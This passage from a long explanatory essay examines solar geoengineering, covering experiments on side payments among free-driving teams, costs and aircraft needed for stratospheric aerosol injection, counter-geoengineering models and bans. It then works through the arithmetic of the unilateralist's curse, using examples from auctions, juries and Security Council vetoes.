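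In one version, any team could offer any other up to 150 tokens for producing less than, more than or exactly a stated amount. In a second, structured version, the keenest teams could only receive offers, and the others could offer 34 or 70 tokens for a level of 2 or 6. In groups of six, the two keenest teams collected the money only if both complied, and then shared it equally. The software enforced every deal in both versions.

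In groups of six, free deals lowered the level only from 9.8 to 9.5, while structured deals lowered it to 8.2. Earnings per round rose from 586 tokens to 605 with free deals, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and to 633 with structured deals. The best possible total was 716, so structured deals closed about a third of the gap.

Part of the trouble is that no team can profitably pay for less cooling alone. To reduce cooling from 10 to 6 in a group of six teams, the payers must give the two keenest teams a total of at least 64 tokens, but each of the other four gains only 40 from the reduction. Two of them could profitably split the payment, but each would rather leave it to others, so the free-driver problem becomes a free-rider problem among the teams that want less cooling.

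Buying off one free driver is also useless if there is another. In 53 cases under the free deals, the keenest teams received two or more offers, and in 36% of those cases all the offers went to the same team. The team left out still gained by raising the level. Payments took place in 68% of rounds with free deals and had little effect. In the structured version they took place in only 28% of rounds but did more good, because nobody got paid unless both free drivers held back.

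Neither problem exists between two teams, yet payments there occurred in only 29% of rounds with free deals and 48% with structured ones. One reason was that people made bad offers. Of the free offers to the keener team, 88% would have benefited the sender but only 28% would have benefited the receiver. Receivers also passed up good offers, accepting only 6 of the 14 free offers that would have helped both sides, compared with 62 of 77 structured ones.

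Ghidoni and colleagues conclude that the short menu accounted for most of the benefit, since it already helped between two teams, where it was the only difference between the two versions. This is encouraging for treaty designers, but it probably overstates how well the structured approach would work outside the laboratory. The experimenters who wrote the menu knew everyone's payoffs and made sure it contained deals that would work, which nobody can do for governments whose real wishes are partly secret.

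The teams seem to have understood the game. Confusion accounted for 7% of their chat about offers in the free version and 3% in the structured one, while about a third of that chat concerned how useless the offers were. But teams could not talk to each other. Ghidoni and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments on private bargaining allowed free conversation and typically ended in efficient deals, while those that didn't allow it had results much like theirs. They tested payment without negotiation, so the most useful next experiment would let the teams talk to each other.

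### From students to states

The stakes were tiny. Two tokens were worth one euro cent, so a student lost 5 cents when the level was one unit away from their ideal. Ghidoni and colleagues checked whether low stakes explained the shortage of good offers and found that teams with the most to gain were no more likely to make one. But even those teams could gain only 80 tokens, or 40 cents, which is little evidence of how a government that expects a famine would act. Larger stakes would give the losers more reason to organise a payment, but might also make the free driver refuse it.

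Repetition appears to matter less than one might expect. Bologna's teams and Wyoming's students both arrived at 10, although only Bologna's teams stayed together and could have built up trust or taken revenge. But temperature changes did not carry over between rounds, and players could not use trade, aid or armies to put pressure on each other. Abatayo and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of military action might restrain a free driver.

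Such gaps are common in this field. In *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies, of which 92 used only students, 21 drew on groups such as policy-makers or affected communities, and 17 let players communicate. They found none that compared the same game with and without a mention of the climate. They also object that most games represent cooperation as giving money towards a common goal, when in reality it often means refraining from something harmful. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the public good-or-bad game, in which the players who want the most produced cooperate by producing less.

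Ghidoni and colleagues defend their method only as groundwork for later research. They note that real talks involve secret offers, hidden preferences and far more parties, but also years of meetings and established negotiating blocs. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, argue that laboratory games are particularly useful for studying policies with no real-world counterpart. In their game, players first spent money on cutting emissions and then chose a level of cooling for free, under the best-shot rule. The resulting level was about 25% above the best one.

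That defence is reasonable given the alternatives. More than 25 foreign and security policy experts took part in a tabletop exercise for *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes*, about a fictional plan to cool the planet in 2030. These experts are far more like the people who would make such decisions than undergraduates are. But a single exercise has no comparison group, and the organisers of a similar one concede in Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* that these methods don't produce validated empirical results.

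A game can show that an incentive works on people who understand it, and that a remedy can fail even under favourable conditions. Side payments failed in Bologna although every team knew what the others wanted and nobody could break a promise. Governments would have neither advantage. They would have diplomats to negotiate for them, but the experiments don't show how much diplomats would help. Governments also answer to voters and lobbies, which Heyen and Tavoni would like future experiments to include.

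In the newest experiment, reported in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) studied emissions cuts while varying how well the cooling technology worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally cut emissions more when the technology was available, but the increase was smaller when the technology was more effective and its effects more certain. The players who stood to gain most from cooling tended to cut less, and those it could hurt cut more, which reduced the need for cooling. Cutting emissions is therefore a third defence against a free driver, besides cancelling the cooling or paying for restraint, and a country can begin before anyone deploys the technology.

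## Judging whether one state or company could cool the planet

In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately changing the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but whose members still disagree deeply about money, governance and deployment. In Weitzman's model, any government can cool the planet for free. In practice, a free driver would need aircraft, the money to pay for them and the ability to keep them flying while others object.

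That restriction can change the outcome a lot. In the first five-nation example, the average loss is 0.675 when E sets the level. If only A, B and C could cool the planet, C would set the level at 0.5 and the average loss would be 0.185, not far above the 0.15 under a ban.

### What one degree would take

The particles have to go into the stratosphere, because clouds and rain soon wash them out of the air below it. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, an explainer on stratospheric aerosol injection, puts the best height at about 20 km over the tropics and subtropics. Winds there spread the particles around the world, but the particles last one to two years, so whoever starts has to keep replacing them for decades. Most aircraft cannot fly above about 13 km. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment*,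 reviewed every delivery method they could find and concluded that no existing aircraft could do the job, even with extensive modification.

Flying lower is easier but less effective. The stratosphere begins much closer to the ground near the poles, and according to Reflective's *Aircraft retrofitting analyses*, existing jets could plausibly be refitted to reach 15 km. Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds* reports modelling that supports the idea, though particles released lower down fall out of the air sooner.

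The first three rows below come from SRM360. The last two are Stardust's own estimates, from *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026). Stardust is a start-up in Israel that wants to replace sulphur with manufactured solid particles.

| Programme | Material | Aircraft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stunt with no effect on the climate | 5 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, once | One modified business jet | About $30 million |
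| Arctic flights, 0.1°C of global cooling | 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year | Modified airliners | Billions of dollars a year |
| Worldwide, 1°C of cooling | 10 to 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year | Hundreds, of a new design | Tens of billions a year |
| Stardust, intermediate | 5 million tonnes of particles a year | 500 | $25 billion a year |
| Stardust, full scale | 17 million tonnes of particles a year | 2,000 | $100 billion a year |

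SRM360 expects the Arctic programme to need at least ten years of preparation and the worldwide one at least twenty, though a wartime effort might be faster.

Barrett's 2008 figure of $8 billion a year is now out of date. In 2018, Smith and Wagner estimated a lower average of $2 to $2.5 billion a year, but only for the first 15 years of a programme that would halve further warming. In *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*, Smith (2020) priced such programmes to the end of the century, through three generations of purpose-built tanker aircraft. Hartzmark and Shue take their figure of $10 to $20 billion a year for a full-scale programme from his work. Much of the increase since 2018 comes from pricing more cooling over a longer period.

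Stardust's figures are higher for another reason, which is that engineered particles cost more than sulphur. The company assumes $5 per kilogram for the particles and includes no other costs. A companion paper, *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), sets a target of at most a few dollars per kilogram for flying them up, which at $3 would add $15 billion a year to the intermediate programme. Flying them up could cost more than that, because The Debrief reports a study suggesting that solid particles could need far more flights than models assume. A tenfold increase in flights would raise deployment costs about tenfold.

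Stardust's two programmes would reflect 0.7 and 2.5 watts per square metre. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and warms the planet by 2.3 degrees. On those figures, the programmes would cool the planet by roughly 0.4 and 1.4 degrees, at $60 to $70 billion per degree. Hartzmark and Shue put the damage from climate change at around $10 trillion a year. A country that bears 1% of this loses $100 billion a year, so it would gain from paying for a degree of cooling alone at Stardust's price if that removed at least about two thirds of its damage. At the price of sulphur, removing a fifth would be enough. By Barrett's test, quite a few countries therefore have a reason to act alone.

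### Who has the aircraft, and who could keep them flying

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines whether one state or company could cool the planet by one degree by mid-century, a goal that Horton and his colleagues consider reckless but that some commentators have seriously proposed. They find that only ten states have companies capable of building the airframes or engines: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The aircraft would also need bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten states have access to such bases now, and India may be near enough to the equator, but Germany, Japan and Canada would need another country to host their aircraft.

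A billionaire could pay to cool the planet for a while but could not get the aircraft needed. Boeing, Airbus and their few competitors depend on their home governments for orders and money, and Horton and colleagues think none of them would build the aircraft against its government's wishes.

They argue that only two of the ten states, the United States and China, could carry on against strong opposition. They give India as an example of a country that could not, because its drug industry depends on ingredients from China, its armed forces depend on Russian spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. Horton had already called unilateral geoengineering a myth in the title of a 2011 article, and even Stardust's researchers quote him with approval. Yahav and colleagues describe a lone programme as technically conceivable but "unlikely to be politically durable" over the decades it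 would have to last.

It would also be hard to hide. If each flight carried 20 tonnes, the larger of the two payloads Stardust considers, the intermediate programme would need 250,000 flights a year, or nearly 700 a day. If the aircraft take twenty years to develop, a government that began today would have them in the late 2040s, and its rivals would see it building them during that time.

Hartzmark and Shue instead expect deployment to become more likely as warming worsens, either because a vulnerable country acts alone or because its threat to do so pushes others into a joint programme. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hartzmark and Shue show that vulnerable countries have a motive,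 while Horton and colleagues show that most of them lack the means. SRM360 points out that the countries with the means are generally less vulnerable to climate change, and its guide to *Unilateral deployment* adds that even powerful countries face constraints that weaken their motive to act alone.

The weakest part of the case against unilateral action is the claim that superpowers can stop everyone else. Horton and colleagues support it with the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they count as a case of joint opposition ending a harmful activity. It did eventually end, but France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and American technical help seems to have helped persuade both to move their tests underground. If a country cooled the planet by half a degree per decade,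 the rate Horton and colleagues assume for their programme, it would achieve about half a degree of cooling by holding out as long as France did, and more than 0.8 degrees by holding out as long as China did. However, a cooling fleet is an easier target than a test site because it has to fly every day from known bases.

A programme may also start small, a difficulty that Horton and colleagues themselves raise. Each of the ten states could begin one large enough to measure around the world but small enough for the state to deny causing significant harm. One widely discussed plan begins with 35,000 tonnes of sulphur in its first year. That is 70,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, or about ten flights a day carrying 20 tonnes each.

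A small start matters because cooling becomes more dangerous to interrupt as it grows. If the flights stop, the warming they were offsetting returns within one to three years, and the more they were offsetting, the worse the shock. If opponents wait until the programme is doing obvious harm, stopping it may do even more harm. The best time to object is therefore at the beginning, even though there is less to object to then.

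The prediction of unilateral action also assumes that the United States and China care. In early 2025 Horton and colleagues found no official position in either country. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that both have since begun to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security, and Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies looking for a strategic edge. If they are right, a third country would find it harder to act unnoticed, but a clash between the two countries that matter most would become more likely.

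### What the prospect alone might do

Cooling could affect the economy before anyone attempts it. If investors expect someone to cap temperatures later, carbon emitted now looks less harmful and companies that sell fossil fuels look more valuable. In Hartzmark and Shue's baseline, allowing for geoengineering raises the present value of these companies by 6.5% and lowers the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more tonne of emissions) by about 3.4%.

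The advantage to fossil-fuel companies is temporary. As the cooling masks more warming, stopping it suddenly becomes more dangerous, and assets that add carbon to the air become a liability. Cooling also lowers carbon prices, which initially holds back research into removing carbon from the air. In the model, this research stays below the level it would otherwise reach until carbon dioxide passes 706 parts per million, compared with 427 in the starting year. The danger of a sudden stop then makes removal valuable enough for the research to catch up.

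These figures come from a calibrated model, not from measurements of what investors believe. They also depend on the threat to act alone being credible, which Horton and colleagues doubt. Hartzmark and Shue find that the social cost of carbon falls much more when deployment comes earlier, so if the threat became credible decades later than they assume, the effect today would presumably be smaller than 3.4%.

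### When the other side can push back

Weitzman left out counter-geoengineering, and adding it changes his prediction. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, uses a model with two sides, a hot one that wants a cooler world and a cold one that wants a warmer world. Let $g_H$ and $g_C$ be what each side does to the temperature, negative for cooling and positive for warming, and let the result be $y=g_H+g_C$. Side $i$ wants $y_i^*$ and suffers the loss

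$$L_i=(y_i^*-y)^2+z\,(g_H^2+g_C^2)$$

The second term is the risk of intervening in the climate, which both sides bear whoever intervenes. $z$ measures how large they think that risk is. In Lehmann's example, the hot side wants −2, the cold side wants +1, and $z=1$.

If only the hot side can act, it cools the planet by 1 unit. If the cold side can respond, its best reply is to warm the planet by 1 unit. The hot side's best reply to that is to increase its cooling to 1.5 units, and the cold side then increases its warming to 1.25. These replies converge on 1.67 units of cooling and 1.33 units of warming, which together lower the temperature by only about a third of a unit.

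| Outcome | Temperature change | Loss to the hot side | Loss to the cold side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Only the hot side can act | −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Both act without an agreement | −0.33 | 7.33 | 6.33 | 13.67 |
| Both agree on −0.33 and share the work | −0.33 | 2.83 | 1.83 | 4.67 |

The agreement reaches the same temperature as the contest with a ninth of the activity, so Lehmann concludes that the two sides have a strong reason to cooperate. Lehmann sees this as a stark contrast with Weitzman's free driver, but the contrast comes from the models' different assumptions.

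The power to push back reduces the cold side's loss from 5 to 1.83 if the two sides then reach an agreement, but raises it to 6.33 if they don't. If they fail to agree with probability $p$, their combined expected loss is $4.67+9p$, which is lower than the 7 under the free driver only when $p$ is below about 26%. Laboratory groups with the power to cancel failed much more often than that, though they could not negotiate.

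An agreement also has to survive the temptation to cheat. Suppose that cheating ends cooperation for good, and let $\delta$ be the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with this one. Lehmann searches numerically for the agreement that is hardest to break, and finds that it aims for the same temperature as the contest. The algebra gives the condition for it to hold exactly:

$$\delta\ge\frac{z}{3z+2}$$

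With $z=1$ the threshold is 0.2. The two sides' wishes do not appear in the formula, because the gain from cheating and the punishment for it both grow with the square of the gap between those wishes. The threshold rises with $z$, which worries Lehmann because agreements are then weaker when people think geoengineering is riskier. Their fear makes the contest milder and therefore a weaker punishment. But the threshold never exceeds one third, so a government that discounts the future by 5% a year would keep the agreement unless its rival took about twenty years to notice the cheating. If this model is roughly right, reaching an agreement is harder than keeping one.

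The two sides could also agree to a ban, which the cold side prefers. A ban requires more patience from the hot side, which must value the next period at least 0.375 times as much as the current one, but the total loss is only slightly higher than under joint cooling. In their 2019 analysis of counter-geoengineering, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz found that the power to cancel cooling prevents free driving but can lead to escalation, a moratorium or joint deployment, depending on how far apart the countries' preferences are.

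### Whether anyone would believe the threat

All this assumes that the cold side could cancel the cooling and would choose to. In the five-nation example, A loses 0.75 for each degree of unwanted cooling, so its threat to reverse the cooling is believable only if reversal costs less than 0.75 per degree.

de Bolle and Kolemen (2024), in *Counter-Geoengineering*, argue that Russia could do it cheaply. Russia gains from a longer growing season, fewer deaths from cold and open shipping routes in the Arctic, and it produces a great deal of natural gas, which is mostly methane. Over a short period methane can warm the planet up to 120 times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. By their estimate, letting about 25% of its gas leak would be enough for Russia to cancel a moderate cooling programme in its first few years. The programme they have in mind is the small one that starts with 35,000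 tonnes of sulphur and adds the same amount each year.

Releasing methane to counter the cooling would probably not be cheap for Russia, since it would be throwing away a quarter of the gas it could have sold. As de Bolle and Kolemen acknowledge, the cooling side could respond by releasing more sulphur, though with worse side effects. Methane also stays in the air for about a decade, much longer than the sulphur particles, so if the cooling side gave in and stopped, everyone would be left with the extra warming, including the parts of Russia that are expected to get drier.

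Horton and colleagues describe a Cold War episode in which such a threat failed. In 1961 the United States tried to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but the release failed. The Soviet Union said it would destroy any second belt by launching needles in the opposite direction. The Americans evidently did not believe this and launched again in 1963, and the Soviet Union sent the United Nations a letter of complaint. But the needles did the Soviet Union little harm, and a government that blamed a failed harvest on someone else's aerosols might well respond more forcefully.

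### Partners who want the same thing

If no country can act alone, several may act together and choose their partners. Each new member of an emissions treaty helps by cutting its own emissions, but a cooling coalition needs only enough members to build the fleet and withstand opposition. Any further member may want a different temperature. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira modelled such coalitions in 2013, using regional results from climate models, and found that countries do best in the smallest coalition that is still strong enough to act.

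Suppose that any three of the five nations together could cool the planet, and that a coalition picks the level of cooling with the lowest total loss for its own members. C, D and E would choose 0.5 degrees. If they admitted A and B, who want less cooling, the level would fall to 0.2 degrees and each founder's loss would rise by 0.075. The founders would therefore rather keep A and B out, even though admitting them would reduce A and B's combined loss by 0.45, twice the founders' combined increase. A and B could compensate the founders for admitting them and still be better off, if the founders were willing to accept payment.

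Exclusion is still far better than free driving here, with an average loss of 0.185, because D and C hold E back. Requiring partners therefore moderates the outcome even when the partners ignore everyone else, as long as they don't all want as much as E.

### Balloons and venture capital

So far, only small actors have openly gone ahead without waiting for governments. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico to test "cooling credits" (ECOticias, *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico*, 2026). Its founder, Luke Iseman, defended his approach in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, saying "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

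He is willing to act as a free driver but lacks the means. SRM360 compares the launches to its five-tonne stunt and says that balloons like these cannot feasibly be scaled up. If each one carried 5 kilograms, a degree of cooling would take about two billion balloons a year, or more than five million a day. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explored whether many private groups with small balloons could together achieve what none of them could alone. Even if they could, cooling would depend on the sum of many contributions, as warming does, and no single balloonist would decide for anyone else. Make Sunsets may run out of money before it can try. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported on 2 December that it had 13 months of cash left.

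Stardust has more money, and Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that it hopes to have governments as customers. By the company's estimate, $75 million would pay for about one day of its intermediate programme. Yahav and colleagues, three of whom work for Stardust while the fourth advises it, call deployment premature and want governments to lead any test large enough to affect the climate. The economist Gernot Wagner is less sure that the company can wait. He says in Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* that its investors' need for a return could "drive the timelines".

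Stardust's main proposal for governing the technology is to mark its particles. Each batch would contain its own mix of trace elements, so that a laboratory could sample the stratosphere and identify the maker. Kushnir (2026) repeats the case for a wider audience in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*. Marking would help partners check on one another, which matters because most of the threat in Lehmann's model depends on cheaters being caught. But an outsider using ordinary sulphur would leave no mark. Sampling would show that somebody was adding particles, but Yahav and colleagues concede that it would not show who if the programme were small. Stardust also sells what it says governance needs, and one of its own examples shows how little measurement can achieve, since a worldwide network of sensors detected all six North Korean nuclear tests but the treaty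 it was built for has never come into force.

Neither company could cool the planet, but Stardust could enable more governments to do so. A government that bought a tested particle and a monitoring system from Stardust would save years of research, though it would still need the aircraft.

### What the bans reach

Mexico responded to the balloons by announcing in early 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida followed in 2025. Hartzmark and Shue list similar recommendations from other bodies. An advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council wants to prohibit the development of the technology, and Germany's environment agency wants an international agreement not to use it.

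Such bans can stop a start-up from launching balloons in Mexico or Tennessee, but they cannot keep out particles released elsewhere, because stratospheric winds carry them around the world within weeks or months. A ban has more effect in a country whose airfields a fleet would need. Germany, Japan and Canada, for example, could not run a worldwide programme without tropical airfields in other countries, so a refusal from the likely hosts would constrain them far more than a law in Tennessee.

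Treaties have done little to restrain the most powerful states. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, apart from small scientific studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In February 2024 Switzerland made a much more modest proposal for a UN expert group on solar geoengineering, but de Bolle and Kolemen note that the UN Environment Assembly could not agree to it.

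Hartzmark and Shue suggest that opponents should support research instead of trying to prevent it, because a vulnerable country might hold back if it had good evidence that cooling would hurt it more than warming would.

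## Calculating how often well-meaning actors go wrong

Better evidence would restrain such a country only if it had misjudged the effects of cooling. The unilateralist's curse concerns misjudgements of this kind, and Bostrom and colleagues' model of it is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose that $N$ actors could each undertake the same initiative. Its true value to the common good is $V$, which is negative if the initiative is harmful. Nobody knows $V$. Each actor sees $V$ plus a random error of their own, and acts if the total is positive. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. If the initiative is harmful, an actor goes ahead only when their error is larger than $-V$, which happens with probability

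$$p=1-F(-V)$$

Each actor holds back with probability $1-p$. The errors are independent, so all $N$ actors hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose an initiative has $V=-1$ and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes wrong when their error is more than one standard deviation too high, so $p$ is about 16%. The second row of the table shows what happens as more actors become able to act.

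| True value | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | 3% |

The chance first passes 50% with five actors. Bostrom and colleagues write that four are enough, but the exact figure for four is 49.9%.

The size of the harm matters at least as much as the number of actors, which gets most of the attention in discussions of the curse. Going from ten actors to twenty raises the chance that the initiative goes ahead from 82% to 97%. Doubling the harm with ten actors cuts it to 21%, because a larger harm is harder to mistake for a benefit. The harm matters relative to the spread of the errors, so if everyone's estimates were twice as scattered, an initiative worth −2 would go ahead as often as one worth −1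 does in the table.

Multiplying the chance by the harm gives the expected loss. With five actors this is 0.42 for an initiative worth −0.5, 0.58 for one worth −1 and 0.22 for one worth −2. In this model, the expected loss is therefore greatest for moderately harmful initiatives, which are bad enough to matter but not so bad that every actor can see the harm.

That conclusion relies on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, extreme errors are more common, and twenty actors would undertake an initiative worth −3 about 13% of the time instead of 3%. There is some reason to expect large errors about the worst harms. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so each actor has to rely on a theoretical model, and different models give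 very different answers.

### One mistaken yes is enough

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, so a single actor is as likely to take an initiative worth −1 as to pass up one worth +1. Each mistake has a 16% chance. One mistake becomes more likely than the other only when several actors can act separately. Five actors miss the good initiative only if all five judge it harmful, which happens about once in 10,000 times. They take the harmful one if any of the five judges it beneficial, which happens 58% of the time.

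Real actors may also be biased. Optimism makes matters worse, though it would do so even with one actor. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that preceded the published article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) allow that the curse could sometimes usefully offset a shared pessimism, but they suspect that such cases are rare. In those cases, a profession that is too pessimistic might do well to let its members act alone. Suppose that every actor underrates initiatives by 1 on average. A lone actor would then miss half of the initiatives worth +1, whereas five actors deciding separately would miss only 3% of them but would go ahead with 11% of those worth −1.

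### Auctions and juries

People who bid for oil knew the same arithmetic. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells how three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, an American oil company, tried in 1971 to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. They said that a bidder who won against fifty others should feel ill. A tract is worth roughly the same to every company, and the companies' estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high.

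Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, reproduced the effect with 419 business students, who bid for jars of coins and piles of paper clips. Each lot was worth $8. The students guessed $5.13 on average, and most bid less than they guessed, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Students also bid much the same whether they had three rivals or twenty-five, although a larger group makes it more likely that the winner has overestimated.

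In the unilateralist's curse, the outcome also depends on the highest estimate, which rises with the number of actors. For an initiative worth −1, the average estimate stays at −1 however many actors there are, but the highest estimate averages +0.16 with five actors, +0.54 with ten and +0.87 with twenty.

This may seem to contradict a well-known result. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their judgements are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the members' judgements to repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The actors in the example meet both conditions, since they judge independently and each is right 84% of the time. A majority vote among five of them would wrongly approve the harmful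 initiative 3% of the time, and a vote among eleven only 0.4%.

But Condorcet's theorem applies to a group that counts its members' judgements before acting. In a unilateralist situation, each of several actors can settle the outcome for all without a vote. If any one of the same eleven people can act alone, with the same information, the harmful initiative goes ahead 85% of the time. Adding competent people makes a harmful outcome less likely when the group votes, but more likely when any member can act alone.

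### When any one actor can block

The same calculation applies to spoiler cases, in which any one actor can stop a good initiative. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. If a United Nations Security Council resolution were worth +1, and the five permanent members judged it with the errors assumed above, at least one of them would wrongly veto it 58% of the time.

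The Council certainly has the right structure. In June and September 2025 the United States vetoed two drafts on the Middle East that SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records as having the support of all fourteen other members. Whether honest error explains many vetoes is another matter. If the five members were equally reliable and their errors independent, each would cast about a fifth of the vetoes. The figures in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) are far from even:

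| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 |
| United States | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
| China | 22 |
| France | 18 |

Some of that gap could arise because members disagree about what is good for the world. But Security Council Report's *The Veto*, a guide by an organisation that follows the Council, describes members using the veto to defend national interests and foreign policy. The Council's record shows how much one member can block, but it is little evidence of how often well-meaning blockers are mistaken.

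### Errors that actors share

The formula's result depends most on the assumption that the actors' errors are independent. If all ten actors make exactly the same error, either all of them act or none do, so the chance that at least one acts falls from 82% to 16%, the same as for a single actor.

Most real cases lie in between. We can model them by splitting each actor's error into a shared part and an individual part, while keeping the overall standard deviation at 1. The table gives the results for ten actors and an initiative worth −1. The last column shows how often the group would go wrong if it pooled its estimates and acted on the average.

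| Share of the error variance that is common | At least one of ten acts | The average of the ten estimates is positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.1% |
| Half | 54% | 9% |
| Nine tenths | 30% | 15% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

When half of the variance in their errors is shared, ten actors are about as dangerous as four or five independent ones, and when nine tenths is shared, about as dangerous as two. But shared errors also make consultation less useful, as the last column shows.

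Judgements made in secret or far apart can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never meet may share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can mislead them all. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper on using AI agents for safety research, warns that agents with the same weights, data and training may produce more closely correlated work than humans would. If ten laboratories consulted copies of one model about a risky experiment, the ten answers might be little more informative than one.

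### Actors who watch each other, or think about each other

Decisions also stop being independent when actors can see what others have decided. Suppose each actor has only a favourable or an unfavourable impression of an initiative, which is right 84% of the time, and that good and harmful initiatives are equally common and have equally large effects. The first actor has an unfavourable impression and declines. The second has a favourable one but sees the refusal, and the two impressions cancel out. If actors decline when the odds are even, the second declines too, and would have done so with either impression. The third learns nothing from the second's refusal and faces the same choice, so everyone declines.

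The first actor's impression then determines what the whole group does. A harmful initiative goes ahead 16% of the time, however many actors there are, and a good one fails 16% of the time. Good initiatives almost never failed when the actors ignored each other.

This works only if refusals are visible and deliberate, and often they are neither. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction, causing an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but if any of them had also kept quiet, he would not have known. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind because he thought Germany might be building a bomb, and his disclosure to colleagues set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

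The simple count also leaves out changes of mind like Rotblat's. An actor who decides against an irreversible action today can reconsider next year, and a single yes is enough for it to go ahead. If five actors made fresh and independent judgements in each of three years, a harmful initiative worth −1 would go ahead with a probability of 93%, as if there were fifteen actors. Most people's opinions change less than that from year to year, so the true figure would be between 58% and 93%.

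The formula assumes that actors take their own estimates at face value, but actors who cannot see each other can still reason about each other. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that taking estimates at face value would be irrational for people who understood their position, because an actor's choice matters only if everyone else has held back. In the essay's model, actors who allow for this sometimes stay silent even when their own impression is favourable. If impressions are right 84% of the time, the essay's formula implies that the chance of a harmful publication approaches 32% as the number of actors grows, instead of 100%. These actors would also miss about 13% of the good publications.

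The essay adapts a result about juries that gives a reason for caution about clever reasoning. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found in *Convicting the Innocent* that when jurors vote strategically, requiring a unanimous verdict can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people.

Evidence from auctions about how people actually behave is mixed. Thaler describes an experiment in which construction managers who bid for contracts in their jobs did no better than students. He also reports that 12 of 18 oil bidders would have earned more by bidding lower. The LessWrong essay cites a later study of federal auctions that found oil companies' bidding impressively rational. But oil companies bid hundreds of times and lose their own money when they overpay, whereas someone deciding whether to release a pathogen's genome may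 face that choice only once, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The naive model probably describes that decision better than it describes bidding in a mature auction market.

### When a decision to act is not final

Armstrong accepts the argument but doubts that it applies as widely as the examples suggest. He argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other chemists would not. The chemist's optimism does little damage because years of testing follow, much of it designed to catch side effects.

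The formula can include such checks. If each mistaken attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, $p$ falls from 16% to 1.6%, and the chance that one of ten actors causes the harm falls from 82% to 15%. This assumes the checks work independently on each attempt, which would not be true if a regulator consistently missed the same mistake.

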